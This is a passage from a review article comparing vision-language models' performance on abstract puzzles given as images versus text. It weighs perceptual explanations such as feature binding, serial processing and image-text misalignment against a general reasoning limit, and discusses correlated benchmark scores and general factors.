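Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues revised the paper in October 2026. They removed this split from the main text and warn against treating such labels as a causal breakdown of perception and reasoning. In the new test, a model describes the puzzle as if to someone who cannot see it, then reasons and answers, all in one response. A second model compares the description with a human-checked reference. Human annotators agreed with its judgment on 92.8% of 1,045 descriptions.

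The test covers 209 puzzles with real-world objects, chosen because they can be described in words without giving away the rule. The researchers reported how often each model solved a puzzle it had described correctly. The last column below, calculated from their other figures, shows how often each model solved a puzzle it had described wrongly.

| Model | Puzzles described correctly | Solved after a correct description | Solved after a wrong description |
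|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 25 of 209 | 52% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 130 of 209 | 69% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 193 of 209 | 91% | 13% (2 of 16) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 of 209 | 91% | 90% (27 of 30) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 177 of 209 | 88% | 88% (28 of 32) |

The three older models usually got a puzzle wrong when they described it incorrectly, but an incorrect description made almost no difference to how often Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from 2026, answered correctly. Claude Opus 5 had described the puzzle correctly in 16 of its 19 failures, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 21 of its 25.

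Those failures may not all be failures of reasoning. A model can leave a detail out of its description and still use it, and newer models can work on a puzzle before they write anything the researchers see. That may be why a wrong description affected their results so little. Even so, the pattern is nearly the opposite of the 1% figure, and poor perception is not the obvious explanation for these two models' remaining errors. The 209 puzzles are also among the easier ones. The test does not cover the abstract puzzles, on which GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 70.9% and people averaged 90.3%.

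Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also gave three of the models the checked descriptions alongside the images. LLaVA-1.6 gained 41.7 points on sequence puzzles. GPT-4o, which already described nearly everything correctly, gained 2.0 to 5.9 points depending on the puzzle type, and still missed 10 to 17%. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they do not credit the gains to perception alone, because the model may also benefit from having the content as text.

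### Scores that overstate and understate ability

Any comparison of text with images has to allow for misleading scores in one format or both. Beger and colleagues used cognitive science's distinction between performance, which is the score a test-taker gets, and competence, which is the underlying ability the test is supposed to measure. A test-taker can score above their competence through lucky guesses, or below it, as when a pupil takes a mathematics exam while still learning English.

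Beger and colleagues found the gap between o3's scores on text and on images as part of a larger comparison. They gave three models all 480 ConceptARC tasks in both formats, with and without Python tools, which let the models write and run code.

| | Text | Text with Python | Images | Images with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
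| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | | | 73.0% | |

The rules are the same in both formats, so o3's much lower score on images cannot mean that it could not work out the rules. The models often made errors as basic as getting the size of the grid wrong, which is enough to fail a task. Python helped o3 a great deal with images but not with text. With images, the models used it to run computer-vision software that read the grid, which suggests that the code mainly improved how o3 read the puzzle. The image format also required the models to convert colours to digits, because they still had to answer in integers, while people drew their answers in an editor.

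Each model also had to state its rule in words, and the researchers sorted these rules into three groups. An *intended* rule captures the idea the task's designer had in mind. An *unintended* rule fits all the demonstrations but relies on something else. An *incorrect* rule does not fit the demonstrations.

One task asks the solver to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the intended rule, which was to remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stands for each colour, and removing the first two. The researchers classed this rule as unintended because it happened to fit every demonstration, even though it gave a wrong answer on the test grid. They classed o3's rule, which was to remove all the smallest objects, as incorrect because it did not fit the demonstrations.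 Classifying the rules takes some judgement. When four annotators independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs of annotators agreed 84.8% of the time on average.

With text input and access to Python, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of their correct answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for about 19%. The share for people was about 7%. So a model's score on text can overstate how well it has grasped the ideas ConceptARC is meant to test.

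The human figure is less certain than it looks because about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers were missing, unclear or otherwise impossible to classify. If all of these had been unintended, which is an extreme assumption, the human share would have been about 26%, close to o3's. People also worked from pictures, where colours have no numerical order, so they could not use shortcuts that depend on numbers. In one task, o3 picked out the cells to recolour by noticing that their colour had the lower number. People might use such shortcuts too if they worked from digits, but Beger and colleagues say that nobody has tested this.

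With images, the scores erred in the other direction:

| Images with Python | Intended rule | Correct grid |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 40.0% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.5% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.4% | 6.9% |

o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all identified the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, Gemini four times as often. The researchers found visual errors, such as wrong dimensions, misplaced objects or confused colours, in 49% of o3's answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's.

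Both sides of the argument can use this study. It supports the poor-perception view because the same models solved most of the tasks as text but few as images, and with images they sometimes gave the right rule but the wrong grid. A defender of the general-limit view could cite the text results, where o3 received the exact value of every cell without an image encoder, yet a quarter of its successes did not rest on the intended idea. People wrote about objects and shapes, while the models more often wrote about cells, rows and values. On this reading, the text scores concealed the models' lack of humanlike abstraction.

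The case for poor perception is the stronger of the two. An unintended rule still has to fit every demonstration, so a model that finds one has formed a new rule from a few examples, which is the ability it lacks according to the general-limit view. In those cases, o3 lacked the human tendency to look for objects first, which rows of digits do little to encourage. But poor perception does not explain all the failures with images. o3 failed to give the intended rule for 60% of the images. Some of those failures must have come from misreading the grid, since a misread grid leads to a wrong rule, but the number cannot be determined from the study.

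### Text against images on newer models

Several teams repeated the comparison in 2026 with newer models. If weak vision were still the main obstacle, text should win nearly every time.

The view that models fail to see the puzzles does hold for some tasks that require exact reading. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31% of mazes from images and 90% from text grids. The paper attributes nearly all of the difference to the step where the model turns the picture into a grid, because the same search method succeeds once the grid is right. But GPT-5.4 solved 91% of the mazes from images, so this was a weakness of one developer's model, not of vision-language models in general.

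*Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) suggests what such a weakness may consist of. The experimenters showed Claude Opus 4.6 images of 15-by-15 grids and asked it to copy out which cells were filled. It did far better when text symbols marked the cells than when plain filled squares did, and gridlines hardly helped. Because both versions were images, the results with symbols show that the model could take in a grid through its image encoder. It was much worse at locating shapes that are not characters, which would put it at a disadvantage on a test made of coloured squares.

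The gap between image and text input is smaller in a more recent model, although the task is not a puzzle. *CueClash* (2026) tests judgements about how objects are arranged in three-dimensional scenes. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 85.7% of the time when given images and 95.5% when given the objects' ground coordinates as text.

On ARC-AGI-3, models can score higher when they receive images instead of numbers. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) started from ARC Prize's standard setup, in which GPT-5.6 Sol received each frame of the game as a grid of numbers. The model scored 13.33, where 100 roughly means matching the number of actions that first-time human players need. When the team replaced the numbers with pictures, the score rose to 47.32.

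They then gave the model more time, a running conversation, a place to keep notes, a store of every past frame, and tools for enlarging parts of a picture and reading exact pixel values. With all of this, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.00. The largest late gain came from letting it look back at stored frames and zoom in, which raised the score from 70.05 to 94.10. This fits the poor-perception view, since a model normally encodes an image once and may lose details that matter later. But when the team brought back the number grids and kept everything else, the model did about as well as with pictures, though it used more than twice as many tokens per game. So the text format was a serious handicap only in the bare setup, and a score of 13 was weak evidence of whether the model could reason through the games. Han and colleagues caution that the public games may have been in the models' training data.

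Results like these have led some researchers to use "perception" for more than the reading of images. Banwait, who found the same advantage for pictures in a single ARC-AGI-3 game, also calls it a perceptual problem when a model loses track of the layout in a grid of digits. He also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a harder level of the game. With only screenshots, it used all its actions on objects that do nothing. After reading a briefing on what each object was and how the game worked, it finished in six actions. Banwait concludes that the model could plan all along and had only misperceived the board. However, players of ARC-AGI-3 are supposed to discover what the objects do, so the briefing gave away much of the puzzle. If perception includes figuring out how a game works, the view that models fail because of poor perception becomes very hard to refute.

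Other comparisons don't consistently favor text or pictures. On one type of task in *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of abstraction and analogy, Gemini 3 Pro went from 0% with text alone to 100% when it also had pictures. Pictures lowered scores on some other types, and which types differed between Gemini and GPT. *Lost in Perception* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash could solve 61% of the physics problems it had failed once it had a perfect human-written caption for the diagram. Llama 4 Maverick could solve only 7% of its failed problems this way, presumably because it could not do much of the physics either.

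Pictures can also hinder a model after it has recognised them. *CREATE* (2026) turns word-association puzzles into pictures, so that a Danish flag, a French horn and a bear claw should lead to "pastry". Models sometimes named every picture correctly but missed the link, although they found it when given the same words as text alone. These are verbal puzzles that depend on knowledge, so the result may be weak evidence about matrices or grids. But it shows that a gap between performance on text and on images does not always come from a failure to recognise the pictures.

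### Separating what a model sees from what it infers

Most of these comparisons change the format and the accuracy of the information at the same time. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) avoids this with a task that resembles a Bongard problem. The model sees one picture of an invented animal that belongs to a new category, and several of animals that do not. Each animal has a shape, a texture and a pattern. If the animals outside the category share the first one's texture and pattern, its shape must define the category. The model then decides whether new animals belong.

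The researchers tested each open model in three conditions. The model worked from its own written list of each animal's attributes in the first, the correct list in the second, and the rule itself in the third. The first two conditions both supply attributes as text, so the difference between their scores shows how much the model's score drops because it misreads the pictures. The difference between the second and third shows how much it drops because the model has to find the rule. The scores below are for the largest model in each family, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect.

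| Model | Own attributes | Correct attributes | Correct rule | Lost in seeing | Lost in finding the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.714 | 0.777 | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.223 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.719 | 0.849 | 1.000 | 0.129 | 0.151 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 0.681 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.278 | 0.041 |

The three models did about equally well when they worked from their own readings of the puzzles, but for different reasons. InternVL3.5 was poor at seeing the attributes and very good at using them. Qwen3-VL lost more than three times as much in finding the rule as in seeing the attributes. Perception was the bigger problem for InternVL3.5 only in versions with at least 8 billion parameters; in smaller versions, the bigger problem was finding the rule. A researcher who tested only one of these models could have found clear support for either the poor-perception view or its opponents, depending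 on the model.

Ogata and colleagues did not run these conditions on the strongest commercial models, but they found that a different kind of help improved those models' scores. When the prompt specified only which animals belonged to the category, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.714 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.748. The scores rose to 0.886 and 0.904 when the prompt explained that a single shape, texture or pattern defined the category. This prompt did not give the rule or identify any attribute in any picture.

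Noticing the right kind of feature is hard to classify as either perception or reasoning. *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) describes two competing circuits in vision-language models: an early one that groups images by the surface features of their objects, and a later one that groups them by the abstract relation between the objects. Models were more likely to match images by relation when the individual objects varied less, and more capable models did so more often. When the early circuit dominates, a model may identify every object correctly and still pick the wrong match because it compares the objects instead of the relation between them.

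## The view that one visual weakness lies behind many failures

The vision-language models that failed abstract puzzles in 2023 and 2024 also failed tasks that need hardly any reasoning. They miscounted shapes, overlooked a target among similar objects and attributed one object's colour to another. Some researchers suspect that these failures, and at least some of the puzzle failures, occur because models have trouble with pictures containing several objects. Like the general-limit view, this explanation attributes many failures to one cause, but that cause is in vision and should not affect reasoning from text. It is also more specific than the poor-perception view, because it predicts which pictures a model will misread.

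### Keeping features attached to their objects

A model shown a picture of a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle might report a yellow X. Both the color and the shape are in the picture, but the model has combined features from two different objects. Psychologists call this mistake an illusory conjunction. Their term for keeping each feature with its own object is binding.

Mixing up which features belong to which object is a side effect of an efficient way to store information. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, contrast two schemes. In a conjunctive scheme, every combination of features has its own code. With eight colours and eight shapes, a system needs 64 codes, and learning about green triangles doesn't help it with green squares. A compositional scheme needs only 16 codes, one for each colour and each shape, and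 whatever the system learns about green applies to every green object. But if the system uses these codes for all the objects at once, a green X and a yellow triangle activate the same four codes as a yellow X and a green triangle, so it needs another way to record which colour goes with which shape.

People solve this problem by attending to objects one at a time. In the psychologist Anne Treisman's feature integration theory, summarised in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026), attention selects one location and joins the features it finds there. When people have to answer too quickly to do this, they too make illusory conjunctions. A vision-language model processes all the patches of an image in parallel, so it may make the same mistakes even without time pressure.

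If this explanation is right, the shared codes that lead to binding errors also help models generalise. Campbell and colleagues point out that a model with a separate code for every combination of features would have no binding problem, so the errors suggest that models have learned shared codes. They warn that ordinary training on crowded scenes might reduce the errors only by making models give up those codes.

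### Search, counting and description

Campbell and colleagues tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Ultra 1.5 on tasks that psychologists use to study binding in people. In the easy version of a search task, the model had to say whether a picture of red circles also contained a green one, which only requires noticing green anywhere in the picture. All four models were always right, whether there were 4 red circles or 50.

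In the hard version, the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts. Every picture contained green letters and Ls, so the model had to find both features in the same object. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as the researchers added more. The number of objects made no difference in the easy version, so it cannot explain the drop by itself. The same drop occurred when models looked for a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, so the result does not depend on telling an L from a T.

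The models also counted accurately up to about five objects, but were much less accurate with six or more. People who estimate a number at a glance have a similar limit. The models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects looked the same. Campbell and colleagues take this as more evidence of interference between shared codes, but this extends the idea of binding beyond matching features to objects. Swapping features between identical objects changes nothing, so the models must have had trouble keeping the objects themselves apart.

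Image generators showed a similar limit when the researchers asked them to draw a given number of objects. *AMVICC*, a benchmark that covers 11 multimodal models and 3 image generators, also finds that models that read pictures and models that draw them often fail in the same ways, although some failures occur only in one model, or only in reading or only in drawing.

The researchers designed the third task to measure the risk of interference directly. Each model listed the colour and shape of every object in a scene, and the researchers counted the scene's feature triplets. A triplet is a set of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. The green X, green triangle and yellow triangle form one, because two are green and two are triangles. The models made more errors in scenes with more triplets. The researchers counted errors as the number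 of changes needed to correct the model's list, so the count also includes objects that the model left out or invented. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* treats inventing an object as a separate kind of mistake, which a model can make even when it binds features correctly.

### From crowded scenes to analogies and matrices

Campbell and colleagues connected these results with reasoning by using 200 simple visual analogies. Each has a source pair of objects and two target pairs, and the model must choose the target pair whose objects are related in the same way, such as having the same shape but different colours. They either showed all three pairs in one image or gave each pair its own image. Separate images leave the rule unchanged but make it harder to mix up features from different pairs.

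| Model | Analogies solved, one image | Analogies solved, three images | All features named correctly, one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 91% | 99% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Ultra 1.5 | 56% | 60% | 100% |

GPT-4V's results fit the binding explanation. When the image was split, its accuracy at naming all the features rose from 85% to 100%, and it solved more analogies. GPT-4o and Claude had almost no room to improve. Gemini named every feature correctly in the single image but still did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Splitting the image raised its score by only four points, within the margin of error. A binding problem therefore cannot explain most of Gemini's failures, and Gemini was the only model that did badly.

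Even GPT-4V's improvement may have had another cause. Separate images also show which objects form a pair, and they may let the encoder use more visual tokens for each object.

Campbell and colleagues left matrices to future work. *How Far Are We from Intelligent Visual Deductive Reasoning?* (2024) provides the most direct evidence of binding errors in an abstract puzzle. Its researchers asked models to describe the cells of Raven's matrices. In one error, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, the model described the middle-right cell as a triangle with an X inside, mixing elements of that cell and its neighbour. Such errors became much rarer when the 2024 researchers cut the matrices into separate images, both in three hand-made examples and in 60 from RAVEN. However, models that make fewer errors in describing a matrix may not solve more matrices.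 The models also tended to repeat their descriptions of earlier cells, a mistake that better binding would not necessarily prevent.

Matrix puzzles should be hard for a system that binds features badly, because their designers build them from a few shared features. But neither a wrong answer nor a right one reliably shows how well a model binds features. For example, a two-by-two matrix might have a green triangle and a green X in the top row, and a yellow triangle below the green one. The missing piece is a yellow X, which is also what a model would produce if it mistakenly combined the yellow of the triangle with the shape of the X. The model could therefore choose the right option because of a binding error.

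### What human reaction times predict

In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) propose a broader weakness, which is that models lack visually grounded serial processing, the ability to work through a picture step by step. Binding features in a crowded scene requires this ability, but so does imagining a letter turning, where there are no features to swap between objects. If people take longer on some problems because those problems need more visual steps, models should do worst on the ones that take people longest.

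The researchers tested this on three tasks:

- **Geometric oddballs.** Five of six drawings follow a geometric rule, such as two lines being parallel, and the solver picks the one that breaks it.
- **Counting.** The solver counts up to eight shapes, which may overlap and may have the same colour or different colours.
- **Mental rotation.** The solver decides whether two letters are the same letter at different angles or mirror images.

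The oddball task is the closest to an abstract puzzle, since the solver has to work out an unstated rule. Across its 37 geometric concepts, the models' accuracy correlated with human reaction time at −0.73, so reaction time accounts for about half of the variation in accuracy between concepts. The correlations were stronger for counting (−0.97) and for rotations of up to 90 degrees (−0.88).

These correlations are indirect evidence, because reaction time does not show what a person was doing. People may take longer because they need more steps, but also because a detail is small, a shape is unfamiliar or two answers look equally good. The last three could also lower a model's accuracy without any deficit in serial processing. In the oddball task, the models' accuracy correlated as strongly with human accuracy (0.75) as with human reaction time, so the results may only show that the same problems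 are hard for people and models.

One result from the counting task is harder to explain by general difficulty. When shapes overlapped, giving each one its own colour raised the models' accuracy from 43.9% to 61.7% but did not make people significantly faster or more accurate. Budny and colleagues suggest that the models use words to keep track of the shapes. A model can list "the red one" and "the blue one", but it has no such labels for identical shapes.

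They also tested whether more serial processing would help, by running models that reason at length in text before answering:

| Task | People | Models answering directly | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric oddballs | 78.2% | 66.9% | 76.2% |
| Counting separate shapes, one colour | 98.7% | 85.0% | 95.6% |
| Counting separate shapes, different colours | 98.5% | 91.3% | 99.7% |
| Counting overlapping shapes, one colour | 69.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
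| Counting overlapping shapes, different colours | 71.8% | 61.7% | 72.1% |
| Mental rotation | 79.6% | 56.7% | 58.1% |

The reasoning models did much better than the models answering directly when words could pick out the objects, but hardly better at rotation or at counting overlapping shapes of the same colour. Budny and colleagues regard this pattern as causal evidence for their hypothesis. But the reasoning models were o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while the models answering directly were four others, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two groups may therefore differ in visual ability as well as in how long they reason.

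On a harder selection of problems, the researchers let o3 use tools to crop and rotate the images. It scored 88.8% on rotation, ahead of people at 75.2%, but only 10% on overlapping shapes of one colour, where people scored 73.5%. The tool does the difficult step in the rotation task, so o3's success there is weak evidence about what it lacked. No single form of help fixed all three tasks. This could mean each form supplies only part of a missing ability, as Budny and colleagues believe, or that the tasks expose different weaknesses.

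The oddball results are the most relevant to abstract puzzles. Reasoning in text brought models close to human performance on the full set, which suggests that a lack of visual steps was not a major obstacle there. It helped less on the hardest oddballs, where reasoning models scored 49.3% and people 58.0%.

### Making a model look at one object at a time

A stronger test is to make a model process a picture serially and see whether its errors disappear. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues did this without any training in *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025). They drew three horizontal lines across each picture, numbered the resulting strips, and told the model to scan them in order. In flat scenes with 10 to 20 objects, GPT-4o's counting accuracy rose from 12.0% to 38.8%. Its score on visual search, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.48 to 0.73. Asking it to think step by step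 about the unmarked picture helped less or not at all.

In a follow-up test of counting, most of GPT-4o's improvement came from the numbers on the strips. It scored 16.9% on plain pictures, 19.1% with unnumbered strips and 31.6% with numbered ones. A full grid, which divides the scene even more finely, gave only 17.4%. This suggests that having an order to follow helped the model more than having smaller regions did. But the method worked unevenly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's counting in the same flat scenes improved by only about two points, and the open model Qwen2.5-VL counted slightly worse in photographs.

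Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, looked for the cause inside the models. They first showed Qwen2.5-VL pictures of single coloured letters and compared the vectors it produced. Letters that shared a colour or a shape had more similar vectors than letters that shared neither, as expected if the model uses compositional codes. They then showed it scenes with 50 letters and measured its attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to the model's next step. When the model searched for a target, its attention went mainly to distractors with the target's colour or shape. This is direct evidence of the interference that Campbell and colleagues had inferred from wrong answers.

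Next they studied Molmo, an open model whose developers had trained it to point, which means writing the coordinates of each object before giving an answer. As Molmo wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention centred on the corresponding object, although its training had not directly targeted its attention. To find out whether the attention produced the coordinates, the researchers intervened as follows:

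1. They recorded Molmo's attention while it pointed to one object, A, and later to another object, B.
2. They ran it again and, when it was about to point to A, replaced its attention with the recording for B.
3. They measured how much more likely it became to write B's coordinates.

The effect was strongest in one of the model's middle layers, where a few attention heads (components that each compute their own attention weights) produced most of it. The researchers named these search heads. After a jump ahead to B, Molmo continued with the object after B and skipped those in between, so it was following an order. Qwen2.5-VL has similar heads. Disabling a few of them greatly reduced its accuracy, while disabling randomly chosen heads had little effect.

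Finally, the researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL on three tasks. Some copies learned to answer directly, and others learned to point to each object before answering.

| Task | Training pictures | Harder test pictures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for a coloured letter | One target among 50 letters | Up to 50 targets, in new combinations of colour and letter | Only the pointing model stayed accurate |
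| Counting shapes | Up to 10 shapes | 11 to 15 shapes, with more or less variety | The pointing model did well; the direct model fell to 0% on larger counts |
| Counting objects in photographs | Up to 10 objects | 11 to 15 objects | The pointing model did better, though both struggled |

The direct model failed at search even though a picture with more targets should be easier, so it had apparently learned some regularity of the training pictures instead of how to search. The pointing model paid much less attention to distractors and more to the target, and Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that pointing eliminates binding errors.

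They also ran a kind of control that Wang and colleagues did not run when they had models describe each picture before solving a puzzle. Some copies of the model wrote dots in place of coordinates, which added text without locating anything. These copies did worse than those that wrote each object's coordinates just before describing it, so the improvement did not come only from writing more.

None of the three tasks was an abstract puzzle. The researchers also tested each copy only on harder versions of the task it had trained on, so the results do not show that learning to point in a search task improves counting, let alone solving matrix puzzles. The experiment shows that serial attention can overcome a binding problem, but not that this problem caused the failures on puzzles. Haputhanthri and colleagues say their method is unlikely to work for a wide range of tasks, because it requires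 examples of correct pointing for each one.

### Whether the fault lies between images and words

If a model confuses the features of two objects, its image encoder may never have recorded which features belong together. Huang and colleagues tested this by measuring binding information, which is how much a model's internal vectors reveal about which objects are in a picture. As a share of everything there is to know, it is

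1 − *H*(*O* | *Z*) ÷ *H*(*O*)

Here *H*(*O*) is the uncertainty about which objects are present before looking at the vectors, and *H*(*O* | *Z*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A score of 1 means the vectors fully determine which objects are present.

Huang and colleagues used pictures with 18 coloured shapes and an image encoder called DINOv2. The encoder's single summary vector held 48.5% of the binding information, while its full set of patch vectors held 92.2%. Vision-language models generally receive the full set, so the language model may get nearly all the binding information and fail to use it. The researchers caution that they extracted the information with small networks trained for that purpose, and that a language model may be unable to do the same.

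*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) suggests how information about which attribute belongs to which object could get lost. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Both record this information, but in different ways, so it has little effect when CLIP matches a picture to a caption. A simple linear transformation of the text vectors recovered the information and improved the matching.

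Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) offer a rival account in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*. Developers usually train the image encoder and the language model separately, then connect them with an adapter. Gideoni and colleagues argue that many failures happen at this connection, because concepts are organised differently in images and in text.

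Suppose that the image encoder represents each concept by a vector *v* and the language model represents it by a vector *w*. A linear adapter that converts every *v* into the matching *w* exists only if every relation of this kind among the image vectors also holds among the text vectors:

if Σ *aᵢvᵢ* = 0, then Σ *aᵢwᵢ* = 0

For example, if the image vector for "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes", the text vectors have to add up the same way. The researchers tested 15,455 analogies, such as Paris is to France as London is to the UK. Text models ranked the right concept among their ten best answers more than 75% of the time, and vision models less than 45%. Many of the concepts, such as countries, are hard to show in a picture. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that the mismatch comes from the data and that making models larger will not remove it.

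They also showed that misalignment can cause a failure. They trained versions of the open model LLaVA-1.5 after removing concepts such as zebras and pizzas from its paired images and text. The encoder and the language model each still represented these concepts, but the combined model named them in only 21.5% of test pictures, compared with 87.3% when trained on the full data. This result has limited relevance to abstract puzzles, because triangles, circles and colours are surely common in the paired data of any vision-language model.

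In another experiment, Gideoni and colleagues trained 37 LLaVA models that differed only in their image encoders. Models whose encoders were better aligned with the language model did better on four benchmarks of simple visual failures, including one on counting the legs of altered animals. But alignment had almost no correlation with performance on Bongard problems or a test of spatial reasoning, which the researchers had included as controls because they judged that both require reasoning. This suggests that misalignment did not hold these models back on Bongard problems, although models this small may do so badly on them that there is little variation to explain.

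Gideoni and colleagues describe most of their evidence as circumstantial, and they have not shown that better alignment would remove the failures. *Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities*, a related paper, says in its abstract that neither reasoning nor examples in the prompt alleviates the failures. But the mismatch may shrink. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that newer, more capable language models continue to become more aligned with vision models when the captions used for the comparison are clean and informative. Alignment between images and text still remained far below that between two models of the same kind.

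The binding and misalignment accounts could both be partly right. An encoder may record that the X is green, but the language model may still lose that information because it cannot fully interpret the encoder's vectors.

### Puzzles given as text

None of these visual causes can explain why a model fails a puzzle it receives as text. Misalignment requires two kinds of representation, and a model reading digits uses only one. The serial-processing account predicts success on text puzzles, because Budny and colleagues accept that models can reason serially in words. Some results fit this prediction. For example, o3 does far better on ConceptARC when given integers than when given images. Campbell and colleagues began to suspect that vision was the problem partly because language models were already good at text analogies.

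Other results don't fit this view. GPT-4 failed most ARC tasks given as arrays of numbers, and many of the open models that Ahrabian and colleagues tested failed matrix puzzles even when a person described the puzzles in words. Most ARC scores come from tests given as text, so a visual weakness cannot explain most of the failures that made ARC famous.

A defender could reply that binding is not only a visual problem. Haputhanthri and colleagues define it as arising wherever a system must connect a shared set of features with several distinct things. A model that reads an ARC grid as digits has to work out which of many identical digits belong to the same object, and it might confuse them just as it confuses coloured letters. But then the weakness would no longer be visual, which would bring this position closer to the general-limit view. A researcher could test the idea by writing grids as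 digits, keeping the rule fixed and varying how many objects share a colour or shape. The Mini-ARC results already count against the idea, because language models did no better on its five-by-five grids, which have room for only a few objects, than on the full-sized tasks.

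## Correlated benchmark scores and the view that skills are separate

Researchers can also look for a shared cause without running new experiments, by checking which of many models' existing benchmark scores rise and fall together. Language models' scores correlate even more strongly than people's. If one underlying ability explains this, a model that fails at puzzles probably lacks something it also needs for other tasks. Anyone who thinks that models' skills are separate has to explain the correlations in some other way.

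### How to extract a general factor

The starting point is a score matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Principal component analysis, a common method, then has four steps:

1. Rescale each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that easy and hard benchmarks count equally.
2. Calculate the correlation between every two columns. Together these numbers form the correlation matrix.
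3. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first component. When all the correlations are positive, so are all the weights, and the component is a kind of average score.
4. Divide the variance of the first component by the number of benchmarks. The result is the share of all the variation in scores that it accounts for.

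If *K* benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component's share is

(1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *K*

If five benchmarks all correlate at 0.8 with one another, the first principal component accounts for 84% of the variation in scores. It would still account for 20% if the benchmarks were uncorrelated, because the first component always accounts for at least as much variation as one benchmark. A high share is therefore less impressive with only four or five benchmarks. Some researchers instead use factor analysis, which excludes variation unique to a single benchmark.

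Either method will extract a first factor from any data, even random numbers. To check whether a factor is real, researchers often use parallel analysis. They shuffle each column so that the scores no longer match the right models, repeat the calculation on thousands of these shuffled tables, and keep a factor only if it is larger than the corresponding factor in nearly all of them.

### How strongly models' scores correlate

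In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were near-copies, so they cut the sample to 591 that were reasonably distinct. Scores on every pair of the 12 text tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% for people.

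Part of this difference comes from the tests. A long test has less random error than a short one, and models can answer hundreds of questions without getting tired. When Ilić and Gignac used only their six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Their tests were also more alike than those in a typical human intelligence battery, which includes spatial tasks.

Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four narrower factors beneath the general one, including fluid reasoning, as psychologists do in people. That model produced negative variances, which are impossible, so they fitted one with a general factor and a single narrower factor for reading and knowledge. The tests they had chosen for fluid reasoning did not all correlate strongly with each other. HellaSwag, one of these tests, asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage. It correlated at 0.95 with a reading test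 but at only 0.45 with an elementary mathematics test that was also supposed to measure fluid reasoning. Ilić and Gignac accept that none of their tests measured fluid reasoning well, and they leave open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what models have learned in training.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a stronger factor in a much smaller sample. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance among the 19 models with scores on all five of his core benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. A rank correlation compares the order of the models instead of their exact scores. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank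 in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in programming almost as well as its rank on another mathematics test.

The number of factors depends on the data and the method. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) credits Burnell and colleagues with the first analysis of this kind, which found three factors across 29 models: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) compiled scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two factors were enough to predict most of the scores. Only 23% of the cells in their table contained a score, so they checked this result on smaller blocks with no gaps.

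| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share of the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
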